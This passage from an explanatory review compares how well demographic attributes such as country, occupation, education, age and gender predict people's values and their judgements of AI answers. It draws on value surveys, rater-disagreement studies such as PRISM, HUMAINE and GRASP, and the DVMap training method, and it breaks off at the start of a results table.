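The way people answer questionnaires could have produced false agreement. People may rate themselves against their neighbours, so that someone traditional by Danish standards and someone traditional by Egyptian standards tick the same box. People in some places may also be more willing than people elsewhere to call everything important. Fischer and Schwartz tested for both effects and ruled them out.

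Their findings are consistent with two compatriots disagreeing on more than half of all questions, because the questions are of different kinds. People who all consider family and personal freedom important can still disagree about divorce law or environmental taxes. Desmet and colleagues found the most disagreement on questions about politics, society and the environment, and the least on questions about perceptions of life. Agreement on abstract priorities therefore gives a developer little evidence about whether people will agree on a specific request.

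### Occupation and wealth

Taras and colleagues rank the attributes differently, with occupation and wealth ahead of country. They pooled 558 publications, of which 419 were journal articles and most of the rest were doctoral dissertations. The respondents were on average 29 years old with 14 years of education, so they were younger and better educated than most populations.

The publications report measurements of four of Hofstede's values. *Power distance* is how far people accept inequality in power as normal. *Individualism* is a preference for acting as an individual rather than as a member of a group. *Uncertainty avoidance* is how nervous people become in unclear or unpredictable situations. The fourth value is *masculinity*, and country explained more of the variation in it than occupation did.

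Country explained 16 to 21% of the variance in each of the four values. Occupation explained about half of the variance in power distance, and it also explained more of the variance in individualism than country did. Education explained nearly as much as country in power distance and uncertainty avoidance, while age and gender explained almost none of the variance.

It is not very surprising that occupation predicts power distance, since people's place in a hierarchy is likely to be related to their views on hierarchy. Five of the seven occupational categories (worker, clerk, professional, middle-level manager and top manager) nearly form a hierarchy, and the other two are kinds of student. The finding may not extend to values that have less to do with rank, and occupation predicted masculinity much less well.

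Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work-related values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. Their figures support this for power distance and individualism but suggest the opposite for masculinity. They did not test the idea directly. A direct test would need to compare people in the same occupation across countries and people in different occupations within the same country.

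Using sample averages obscures the effects of some attributes more than others. A study of managers contains only managers, so its average describes that occupation alone. Few studies recruit only men or only 40-year-olds. Taras and colleagues therefore sorted samples into mostly female, mixed and mostly male, with cutoffs at 35% and 65% men. If men and women differ by 10 points on a scale, a sample that is 80% male and one that is 20% male will differ by only 6 points, and two samples that are each half male will not differ at all. The analysis could easily miss a real difference between the sexes. It could also miss a real difference between ages, because they recorded age as a sample's average.

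*Generation*, the decade in which respondents were born, predicted answers much better than age did, and nearly as well as country for power distance and uncertainty avoidance. But Taras and colleagues calculated birth years by subtracting a sample's average age from the year of the survey. If most samples are people in their twenties and thirties, birth year mainly tracks the survey date. Power distance and uncertainty avoidance have both fallen worldwide, and the survey period alone separated samples about as well as country did. The apparent effect of generation could therefore be a change over time that affected everyone.

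Taras and colleagues also tested characteristics of the society, such as economic freedom, corruption, crime and long-term unemployment, and report that nearly all predicted answers better than country did. Economic freedom and long-term unemployment each accounted for close to half of the variance in power distance. But these characteristics describe countries, so anyone who knows where and when a respondent lived can look them up.

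Such an indicator can outperform country in this analysis because it changes from one decade to the next, while the country label stays the same. It can also differ between places that Taras and colleagues had to merge for lack of data. Their 32 "countries" include all the Arab countries as one unit, Scandinavia as another, and the former Soviet republics as a third. The indicators may help explain why countries differ, but they are a poor reason to ignore where someone lives.

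### Four to eight cultures

Taras and colleagues used *latent class analysis* to find groupings that no single attribute defines. The method assumes that the data come from a small number of hidden classes, each with its own typical score on a value such as individualism. The researcher chooses a number of classes, and the software estimates the typical score of each class and how attributes such as wealth or occupation change the odds of belonging to it. The researcher repeats this with different numbers of classes and keeps the number that fits best.

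Four classes fit the individualism data best, and seven or eight fit each of the other three values. Taras and colleagues conclude that the world has far fewer cultures than countries. The individualism classes followed both personal and national wealth, with poorer people more collectivist, richer people more individualist, and two classes in between. Country was a significant predictor only for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance, and a weak one for both.

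The number of classes is weaker evidence about the number of cultures than it seems. Four classes that run in order from collectivist to individualist may be a single gradient cut into four pieces, just as an analysis of height might sort people into short, medium, tall and very tall. The four values also came from separate datasets, so the method could not identify classes that share a whole set of values. If a society can fall into any of four classes on individualism and any of seven on each of the other three values, there are 1,372 possible combinations, far more than there are countries.

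Country was a weak predictor for much the same reason as the overlapping attributes. The models also included national income, freedom, crime and other facts about countries, so country itself could add only the predictive power that those variables did not already provide.

### How averages can cluster by country while people overlap

Hofstede and his critics have argued for decades over whether nations have cultures. Hofstede has replied that his scores describe nations and should not be applied to individuals. In 2012 he and Michael Minkov published an analysis of regions within countries. According to its subtitle, cultural values "delineate homogeneous national clusters of in-country regions", meaning that regions tend to resemble other regions of the same country. Taras and colleagues describe their approach as similar, except that they also group people by attributes other than geography.

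There are good reasons to expect values to cluster by country. As Taras and colleagues acknowledge, schools, laws and media have mostly operated within national borders, and for most of history few people could afford to travel far. But they also point out that colonial powers drew many borders with little regard for who lived there. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

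Regions can cluster by country even if most people in neighbouring countries have similar values. Suppose country accounts for 7% of the variance in individual scores on a value, region within a country for 1%, and differences between people in the same region for 92%. If a researcher averages the scores of 300 people in each region, individual differences mostly cancel out, and their contribution falls from 92 to 92/300, or about 0.3. The variance between regional averages is then 7 + 1 + 0.3 = 8.3, and differences between countries account for 7 of that, or 84%.

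Country would explain only 7% of the differences between people, even though a map of these averages would show tidy national blocks. Suppose one country's average is a standard deviation above the typical country's, and another's is a standard deviation below. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country will outscore a random person from the second only about 65% of the time.

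Both sides can therefore be right. National averages are useful for studying why some countries have more corruption than others, but the 7% is the relevant share for predicting one user's answers.

If country explains 4.2% of the variance between individuals, as Hofstede reported, then by the same arithmetic it should explain about 81% of the variance among averages of random national samples of 100 people. In their main result, Taras and colleagues found only 16 to 21%. Samples from the same country must therefore have differed from one another far more than chance would allow, plausibly because one study surveyed students and another managers, studies took place decades apart, and researchers used eight different kinds of questionnaire.

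Taras and colleagues' estimate that about 80% of the variation in values lies within countries mostly describes differences between studies and does not measure how much people in the same country disagree. They are still right that national averages are poor estimates of individual values, but Hofstede's 4.2% is better evidence for this than their own figure.

### Ethnicity

Across the 76 countries, Desmet and colleagues found no link between ethnic diversity and disagreement on values (the correlation was −0.03). Germany and South Korea are fairly uniform ethnically but divided in their values, while Pakistan and Egypt are the reverse.

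How well ethnicity predicts answers varies greatly by region. Desmet and colleagues counted the questions on which ethnicity made a statistically significant difference after accounting for age, sex, education and income.

| Region | Questions on which ethnicity mattered |
|---|---|
| South Asia | 67% |
| East Asia | 63% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62% |
| United States and Canada | 51% |
| Western Europe | 31% |
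| Latin America | 17% |

Values and ethnicity also overlap more in poorer countries. Desmet and colleagues suggest that the figure for Latin America could be low because people of different races there mostly share a language and religion. The subject of the question made less difference than the region. Average F_ST was between 1% and 1.7% for every category of question, and ethnicity mattered slightly more for religion, morals and national identity than for work.

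These results depend on how ethnic groups are defined. In the survey's ethnicity variable, more than 99% of Zambians are black. Desmet and colleagues instead used the language people speak at home, and Zambian respondents named 18 languages. In Venezuela everyone reported speaking Spanish, so they used race there. A developer who used the survey's ethnicity variable unchanged would conclude that ethnicity predicts nothing in Zambia, although Zambia is one of the countries where ethnicity and values overlap most.

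The 2017 journal version of the study by Desmet and colleagues keeps the main finding that values vary more within ethnic groups than between them. It adds that public goods provision is also worse where ethnicity and values overlap more.

### Eleven attributes in the United States

Desmet and Wacziarg could compare many more attributes because they used the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans that has included some of the same questions for decades. They kept 76 of the survey's 5,895 recorded items, choosing value questions that appeared at least once in every two rounds. The table gives the average F_ST for each attribute, in per cent.

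| Attribute | 1972–73 | 1996–98 | 2016 | Average, 1972–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Religion | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Age | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Family income | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Work status | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Ethnicity | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Region | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Political party | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Race | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
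| Urban or rural home | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Over the whole period, education and religion predict answers best, and gender predicts them worst by a wide margin. Desmet and Wacziarg point out on the ProMarket blog that answers vary widely among men and among women. Race and urban or rural residence also rank low, although both feature heavily in public discussion of American divisions.

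How much groups differ in their answers depends at least as much on the subject of the question as on the attribute that defines the groups. Averaged over all eleven attributes and controlling for period, F_ST is 2.9 percentage points higher for questions about religious affiliation and behaviour than for the question about marriage, and 2.5 points higher for questions about free speech. The difference in F_ST between education and gender is 1.8 points. Questions about confidence in institutions separate groups only slightly more than the marriage question does. A developer deciding whether to use demographic information may learn more from the subject of the user's question than from the choice of attribute.

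Americans nevertheless disagree with one another. Their average fractionalisation is 0.49, more than three-quarters of the maximum of 0.63 for the number of answer options. Hardly any of this disagreement follows demographic lines.

### Changes since 1972

The American ranking has changed since the early 1970s, when age was the second-best predictor and party was in the middle. By 2016, party had risen to second place, behind religion, and age had fallen to the lower half. A model that used the 1972 ranking in 2016 would have given too much weight to a user's age.

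On average, the groups grew more alike until the late 1990s and have moved apart since. The later divergence is mostly by party and religion, with smaller increases by education, income, race and ethnicity. Region, age and urban or rural residence separate Americans less than they once did. But Desmet and Wacziarg found no clear trend for about half of all combinations of attribute and question.

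The 2021 journal version by Desmet and Wacziarg, which extends the data to 2018, reports similar trends. Divides over religion and political orientation grew, those over income and race followed a mild U-shape, and those over gender and urban or rural residence stayed flat or shrank.

Consensus and separation can change independently over time, just as they can vary independently at a single moment. In 1972, 62% of Americans would have let an atheist give a speech against religion in their community. The figure was 80% in cities of more than a million people and 58% in places with fewer than 10,000. By 2016 it was 80% in the large cities and 78% in the small places. If the two groups had equal populations, F_ST would have fallen from about 6% to less than 0.1%. Americans came to agree more on this question, and the size of the place where they lived almost stopped predicting their answers.

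Views on homosexuality changed differently. In 1990, 83% of people in the smallest places and 78% in the largest cities said that homosexual relations were always wrong. By 2016, these figures had dropped to 45% and 35%. The gap doubled from 5 points to 10 because views changed faster in the cities, but the changes within each group were much larger, at 38 and 43 points. Both groups went from near consensus to being much more evenly divided.

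Desmet and Wacziarg explain the trends with a mathematical model of how values spread. In the model, people mostly inherit values from their parents, feel some pressure to conform to the majority of their own group, and sometimes take up new values that are becoming popular. Someone who disagrees with most of their group can either change their mind or, if the attribute allows it, change groups. When changing groups carries no penalty, it is always the better option, because people can keep their values and still be in the majority. Groups that people can choose therefore end up further apart in their values, and stronger pressure to conform widens the gap.

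They add that the internet and cable news make it easier to mix only with one's own side. This should matter little for gender, because men and women meet every day, or for region, because people in different regions already lived apart. It should matter most for party and religion, where people used to mix to some extent and can change their affiliation. The trends since the late 1990s fit this pattern.

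The fit only modestly supports the explanation. Desmet and Wacziarg classified the attributes after seeing the trends, and they say they are using the model to interpret the data, not to test it. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, whom they cite, found that polarisation had not grown faster in the demographic groups that use the internet more, which counts against the part of the explanation about new media.

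The claim that people have sorted themselves into parties has better support. Later work by Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Cultural Polarization Isn’t New*, found that Americans' deep divisions on moral, religious and social values have been fairly steady for 40 years, but that their alignment with political divisions is new. If so, party has become a better predictor of a person's values mainly because people who share values have gathered in the same party.

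### Where the rankings agree and conflict

Gender predicts very little in these studies, whether researchers use sample averages or individual answers. Education ranks in the upper half of predictors, as does income or class. The individual data are better evidence on both points, since averaging could have hidden a gender difference.

The studies conflict over age, which predicts answers poorly in the pooled studies but ranked near the top in the United States in the 1970s. Age now ranks low there too, which removes part of the conflict. The more serious conflict is over country and occupation. Taras and colleagues rank occupation first for some values, but they used sample averages. Desmet and colleagues show that country separates individuals more than ethnicity does, but they did not test occupation. The General Social Survey analysis uses *work status*, a person's employment situation,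 which does not distinguish a nurse from a lawyer. Settling the matter would require comparing country and occupation in the same analysis, using answers from individuals in many countries. Zhu and colleagues used data of this kind, and their ranking puts country behind religion, income or occupation for some values.

| Attribute | Taras and colleagues: sample averages, 32 countries and regions | Desmet and colleagues: individuals, 76 countries | Desmet and Wacziarg: individuals, United States | Do the studies agree? |
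|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 16–21% of variance | F_ST 7.4% | Not applicable | No: behind occupation on some values in averages, but well ahead of ethnicity among individuals |
| Occupation | About half of variance in power distance, 12.8% in masculinity | Not tested | Work status only, F_ST 1.6% | Unsettled |
| Education | Close to country on two values | Used only jointly with age, sex and income (2.7% of variance) | F_ST 2.4%, highest on average | Yes, fairly high |
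| Income or class | Similar to occupation | Used only jointly | F_ST 1.8% | Yes, fairly high |
| Religion | Not tested | Not tested | F_ST 2.1%, highest in 2016 | One study only |
| Age | Very low | Used only jointly | F_ST 1.8%, down to 1.3% in 2016 | Only for recent years |
| Ethnicity | Not tested | F_ST 1.2% | F_ST 1.5% | Yes, low on average |
| Political party | Not tested | Not tested | F_ST 1.4%, up to 2.3% in 2016 | One study only |
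| Gender | Very low | Used only jointly | F_ST 0.6%, lowest | Yes, very low |

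## Which attributes predict judgements of AI answers

The attributes that predict views on marriage or free speech may not predict how people judge AI answers. None of the surveys behind these rankings asked people to judge what a machine had written. Developers who collect human feedback ask people which of a model's answers is better, whether an answer is unsafe, or how they would like a model to behave.

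A survey question usually raises one issue, but someone rating a chatbot's answer has to weigh its length, tone, accuracy and sometimes its moral position together. Two people with the same views on divorce may rate an answer about it differently because one finds it long-winded, while people who disagree about divorce may still prefer the same answer because it is clearer.

People also don't always choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people wanted from AI systems and found that truthfulness was the most common request. They also checked 50 of the same participants' conversations with language models. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The users may not have noticed the mistakes, but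 a developer who trained a model on their choices would still be rewarding errors.

### POPQUORN, PRISM and later findings

In 2023 Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens released POPQUORN, a dataset designed to measure when raters' demographics matter in tasks such as rating offensiveness and politeness. They found that background affected judgements, and that the attributes that mattered included education, which earlier work had mostly ignored. Researchers who build language datasets had long treated disagreement among raters as noise and kept the majority's answer.

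PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, also collected data on raters, this time for conversations with AI. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included census-representative samples from the United States and Britain. They described themselves and what they wanted from AI, then talked with language models. All were English-speaking online workers, and few came from Africa, Asia or South America.

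Later evidence for demographic effects is mixed. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works on disagreement among raters and conclude that the effects depend on the task. Raters' identities help explain judgements of toxicity and hate speech, but don't consistently explain judgements of word similarity or of whether a text is positive or negative. Even for offensiveness, one study in the survey found that raters' moral values had more influence than their region or culture.

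*Beyond Demographics* (2025) is more negative. It reports training language models to predict how individual people perceive a text and finding no relevant association with the raters' backgrounds. It also points out that some earlier studies found gains from adding demographics but never tried giving the model only an ID number for each rater. That comparison matters because a detailed description, such as a divorced 58-year-old Canadian with a vocational qualification, may fit only one rater in the data. A model can then use the description to recognise that rater and reproduce their habits without learning anything about 58-year-olds or Canadians.

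### Choosing between models

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the largest of these studies, HUMAINE, which the three researchers ran for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research. They asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to two unnamed models at once. The participant then picked an overall winner or called a tie, and did the same for four qualities, such as communication style.

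Petrova and colleagues recruited participants in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. Since everyone has an age, an ethnicity and a political position, a preference could come from any of the three. They separate these influences with a statistical model in which the advantage of one language model, A, over another, B, is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3.

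Here θ is a language model's overall skill, and u is the sum of adjustments for the rater's age, ethnic and political groups. The probability that A wins is proportional to e^η, the probability that B wins is proportional to e^−η, and another parameter sets how often raters declare a tie.

Suppose η is 0.2 for younger raters and about 10% of comparisons end in a tie. Model A then wins 54% of the time and model B wins 36%. If the adjustment for older raters lowers η to −0.1, A wins 40% of their comparisons and B wins 49%. The two age groups therefore rank the models differently, although a large share of each group still prefers the other group's favourite.

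The statistical model is *hierarchical*, meaning it also estimates how much the adjustments vary across age groups, ethnic groups and political groups. If the adjustments vary little across ethnic groups, for example, it pulls each of them towards zero. This makes it less likely that a group will get an unusual ranking by chance. But because the three adjustments are added together, the model would miss a preference found only among, say, young conservatives.

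Age made the most difference to how models ranked. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants.

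If an age group's ranking of 28 models were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average shift would be about 9.3 places. A shift of 2.8 is noticeable, but the age groups still broadly agree. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences, because a slight change in preference can move a model several places when models are close. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically distinguish many of the lower-ranked models. The shift also measures only how much age groups differ from each other, not how much people within each group agree.

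Preferring one model to another is also different from making a value judgement. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information and about 11% were requests for personal advice. Health, sport, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects. When participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, the quality closest to a value, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when they picked an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the conversations people choose do not consistently bring out those qualities. Younger and older people may therefore have differed mainly over which answers they found useful or pleasant to read.

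HUMAINE also compared age with only two other attributes. It did not test gender, education or social class, so it can't show whether age would outrank them.

### What people say they want

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used a part of PRISM in which people imagined instructing a language model on how to behave. People described, in their own words, the traits it should always have and anything they didn't want to see. Answers averaged 40 words.

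One researcher read every answer and recorded which values were requested or rejected, using a list of about fifty based largely on Schwartz's theory. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call moderate. This level of disagreement could hide some real differences between groups.

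Truthfulness appeared in 49% of answers, and no other value appeared in more than 23%. These figures don't reliably measure consensus, because someone who doesn't mention truthfulness may take it for granted. Values that some people requested and others rejected are clearer evidence of disagreement. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether AI should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not and the rest had mixed feelings.

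Gender, education and cultural region were the most consistent predictors, while age was only occasionally predictive. Each regression predicts whether a person made a particular request, so its coefficients are differences in percentage points with the other attributes held constant.

| Respondents | Request | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Help, friendliness and care | −12.5 |
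| Men | Politeness | −5.6 |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | +11.9 |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Truthfulness | +10.7 |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Politeness | −11.2 |
| Latin Americans | Truthfulness | −13.3 |
| People in Germanic Europe | Prudence | +21.4 |
| People in Nordic countries | Customisation | +19.2 |

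Some of these gaps are large, but most of the disagreement is still within groups. About 23% of respondents asked for help, friendliness and care. If half of all respondents were men, a gap of 12.5 points would mean that roughly 17% of men and 29% of women asked for these. F_ST would then be about 0.02, which is higher than the average of 0.006 for gender in the General Social Survey, but 98% of the disagreement would still be among men or among women.

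### How many of these differences are real

By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Running 100 tests on attributes that predict nothing should therefore produce about five significant results. Statisticians call this the *multiple testing* problem.

The appendix to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study contains 16 regressions with 536 coefficients in total. About 27 would be significant by chance alone, and 46 are. Some of the 46 probably reflect real effects, but the count does not show which.

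The true excess of significant coefficients over chance may be smaller. Before running the regressions, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used a separate procedure on the same data to find categories that seemed to predict nothing, and merged them. Keeping every category would have produced more than 700 coefficients, about 37 of them significant by chance. Choosing and testing categories on the same people also makes the p-values smaller than they should be.

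The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 536 tests, the p-value threshold becomes about 0.00009. The gender gap in requests for friendliness easily passes, because it is more than five times its standard error. The greater demand for prudence among people with graduate degrees and people in Germanic Europe narrowly fails. The gender gap in politeness has a p-value of 0.019, far above the threshold.

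Several figures also differ between the text and the appendix. In the text, Central and Eastern Europeans asked for customisation significantly more often, and sub-Saharan Africans asked for diverse viewpoints significantly less often. Both results have a p-value of 0.051 in the appendix. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report a correction for multiple testing, but they call the regressions exploratory and say they ran them to generate hypotheses. The friendliness gap is a good candidate for a follow-up study, and the regional differences need to be tested on new data before anyone relies on them.

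### Agreement about safety and offence

The studies of model preferences and written requests measure separation. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) also measures consensus, by comparing how much a group's members agree with one another to how much they agree with people outside it.

Prabhakaran and colleagues first measure agreement among the members of a group, such as Black women, using Krippendorff's alpha. They then calculate a similar figure for agreement between members and outsiders, and divide the first number by the second to get the *group association index*. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another, so the grouping doesn't help explain who agrees with whom. An index above 1 means that members agree more with one another, so the group has views of its own. An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders, which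 suggests that the group combines people with quite different views.

The last step is a *permutation test*, which checks whether an index could be due to chance. A computer shuffles the demographic descriptions among the raters but leaves each rater's judgements untouched, so the group labelled "Black women" becomes a random set of raters of the same size. It recalculates the index, repeats the shuffle many times, and counts how often a random group gets an index as extreme as the real one. Common tests assume that every judgement is independent, which is false when one person rates hundreds of items. The permutation test avoids that assumption by keeping each person's judgements together.

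Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran many tests, so they use the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises along the list, so that on average no more than 5% of the results it accepts should be false. It is less strict than Bonferroni, and they report results with and without the correction. The uncorrected results need particular caution because they calculate each p-value by counting only random groups on the same side of the median as the real one, so chance alone would give a p-value below 0.05 about 10% of the time.

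They first applied the method to 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each of 104 Americans judged every conversation safe or unsafe, or said they were unsure.

| Group | Raters | Agreement inside the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latino and Latina raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
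| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age had a significant effect alone. Race did, but only for Latino and Latina raters, and gender mattered when combined with race. White men agreed with one another more than with raters outside their group, while white women agreed more with outsiders, so treating white raters as one group hides both patterns. White men were also much more inclined to call a conversation safe, by nearly three to one. Their index is the only one in the table that stayed significant after correction, but it comes from just nine raters, a weak basis for claims about white American men.

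Here too, a developer who wanted one answer per group might reach opposite conclusions about white raters depending on the measure of agreement. Their alpha was one of the lowest of any racial group, but on average 74% of them gave the same answer to a conversation, the highest of any group. Agreement raises alpha only slightly when most answers are "safe" anyway.

In the second dataset, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. People wrote the comments, not AI, but developers use similar ratings to filter model outputs. Region had the clearest effect, with an index of 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, all of which remained significant after correction. The index was close to 1 for the Indian cultural sphere and for the "Sinosphere", the researchers' term for the Chinese cultural sphere. Age had an effect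 this time, with an index of 1.07 for people aged 18 to 30 and 0.85 for those aged 30 to 50. The index was 1.02 for women and 0.98 for men, and neither was significant.

People over 50 in the Sinosphere had the highest index, 2.23, mostly because they agreed so little with outsiders. The index divides agreement within a group by agreement with outsiders, which was only 0.061 for this group. Their agreement with each other (alpha = 0.137) was not unusually high for a random group of that size, so the high index doesn't mean that they had a strong consensus.

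The alphas for all the significant groups in both datasets are below 0.24. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that alpha may overcorrect when one answer dominates, but on this measure even the most distinctive groups were far from unanimous. Their index helps a developer decide which raters to recruit so that a panel includes different views, but it is not evidence that the members of a group share a single view that a developer could give a model.

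### Demographics compared with value profiles

If people in the same demographic group disagree so much, a description of a person's values might predict their judgements better than their demographics would. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, using six datasets that included PRISM and a larger version of the chatbot safety data.

Sorensen and colleagues gave a language model some of a person's past ratings and asked it to write a short *value profile*, with phrases such as "high tolerance for offensive language". They then trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings. In separate runs, this model received the profile, the person's demographics, the past ratings or nothing about the person. The researchers tested it on people who were not in the training data.

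The amount of useful information in a description is

I = H(ratings | item) − H(ratings | item, description),

where H is the average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating. If a description doesn't help, I is zero. This is an estimate of the mutual information between a description and the ratings, limited to what this particular model can use.

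Past ratings were the most informative. Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of that information in all four large datasets. Three of the four included demographics. In two of these, on hate speech and chatbot safety, demographics added only a small and statistically insignificant amount. In the third, a set of American opinion poll questions called OpinionQA, political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics were more informative than the profiles. PRISM had only about 8,000 ratings, so its results were too noisy to support firm conclusions.

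Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into a few groups that shared a profile. In the chatbot safety data, two such groups kept 60% of the useful information and predicted ratings better than grouping people by country, the best demographic alternative. The two groups differed in their sensitivity to toxic language but had a similar mix of demographics. In OpinionQA, by contrast, one group was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, even though the method had no access to anyone's politics. Four profile groups predicted answers better than people's own description of their ideology.

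The comparison favours the profiles, however, because a profile summarises how someone has already rated similar items. "High tolerance for offensive language" nearly restates the ratings it is meant to explain. It would be more impressive if a profile based on someone's views about family or religion predicted which chatbot answers they found unsafe. Demographics also have a practical advantage, since a developer may know a new user's country or age before the user has rated anything.

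Small samples may also have hurt the demographic predictions. Only 80 of the safety dataset's 160 raters were in the training data, too few for a model to learn much about a group like older Asian women. OpinionQA, where demographics did well, has about 10,000 respondents. But demographics also added little in the hate speech data, which has 864 raters, so small samples are probably not the whole explanation. The best predictions generally came from combining demographics with profiles.

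Raters' inconsistency also limits how well any description of them can predict their judgements. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time.

### Why age and gender matter in some studies

Age is the strongest predictor of judgements of AI answers in HUMAINE, and gender is among the strongest in the analysis of PRISM. Ali and colleagues, who trained models on ratings by Americans and Germans, also found gender differences. In pooled value surveys, by contrast, age and gender predict almost nothing.

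| Study | People | What they judged | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues | 23,404 in the US and Britain | Which of two models is better | Strongest of three attributes | Not tested |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | 1,500 English speakers in 75 countries | What they want from AI | Occasional effects | Gaps of up to 12.5 points in the strongest results |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues, chatbot safety | 104 in the US | Whether a conversation is safe | No significant effect | Only in combination with race |
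| Prabhakaran and colleagues, offensiveness | 4,309 in 21 countries | How offensive a comment is | Small effects | No significant difference between men and women |
| Taras and colleagues | Samples from 558 publications | Work-related values | Very low | Very low |

The results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Taras and colleagues pooled answers about subjects such as hierarchy and uncertainty at work. The clearest gender gap in PRISM concerns how warm a chatbot should be, which is a question about communication. Men and women could easily disagree about that while agreeing about hierarchy. Age may likewise affect what people expect from software more than what they consider right. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. In their data, people aged 55 and over declared a tie on task performance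 39% of the time, compared with 32% for people aged 18 to 34.

The studies also measure outcomes in ways that make the same difference look larger or smaller. A model can drop several places because a few percent of people changed their preference, and a gap of 12.5 percentage points looks larger than the same gap expressed as an F_ST of 0.02. Taras and colleagues report shares of variance, which make differences of this size look close to zero. Converting HUMAINE's 2.8 places into a share of variance would require the individual comparisons.

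The samples also differ. HUMAINE covers two rich English-speaking countries and deliberately recruited enough people over 55 to compare them with the young. Taras and colleagues' respondents were young on average, so their sample probably included few older people whose views could have differed.

Whether a study uses sample averages or individual responses probably matters most for gender. Taras and colleagues used sample averages, which can hide a gender gap that the individual judgements in the AI studies can reveal. But averaging can't explain everything, because gender also ranked last among individuals in the General Social Survey. The subject of the questions is a more likely reason for that result. A direct test would have the same people answer ordinary value questions and judge chatbot answers, then compare how well age and gender predict each.

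## Combining attributes into narrow demographic profiles

One demographic attribute reveals little about a person's values, but several together might reveal more. Catholics disagree about many things, and so do retired people, but married, retired, low-income Catholic women in Brazil have much more in common. Zhu and colleagues based their method, DVMap, on this idea. They search survey data for profiles whose members all give the same answer, and train language models on those answers.

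### How DVMap works

The data come from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey and cover ten culturally diverse countries: Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each profile combines country with gender, age, marital status, parenthood, education, employment, type of employer, income, religion and the language spoken at home. Zhu and colleagues sort ages into five life stages and group answers on ten-point scales, such as life satisfaction, into low, medium and high.

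Their "occupation" label is misleading because it refers to the survey's question about whether people have a job, with eight answers such as full-time work, retirement or study. Nurses and lawyers fall into the same category. So when their random forest ranks occupation above country for some values, that isn't evidence that members of a profession share values, even setting aside the known biases of such rankings.

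For each profile and each of the sixteen questions, they calculate the entropy of the members' answers and discard the profile-question pair if the entropy is above zero, so one dissenter in a group of twenty is enough to remove it. A profile can therefore have an answer on family but not on politics. This leaves a corpus of 56,152 samples, each with a profile, a question and an answer.

In training, the model is prompted to play a person with the given profile and to reason in three steps: consider how the person's attributes bear on the question, assess how well each option fits, and choose one. It writes eight responses to each prompt. A response gets one reward if its choice matches the survey answer and another for correct formatting. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then makes responses that beat the average of the eight more likely. There is no partial credit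 for a close answer, so choosing "agree" for someone who strongly agrees gets no more reward than choosing "strongly disagree".

Zhu and colleagues trained four versions of the language model Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and tested them in three ways.

| Test | Samples | New to the model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
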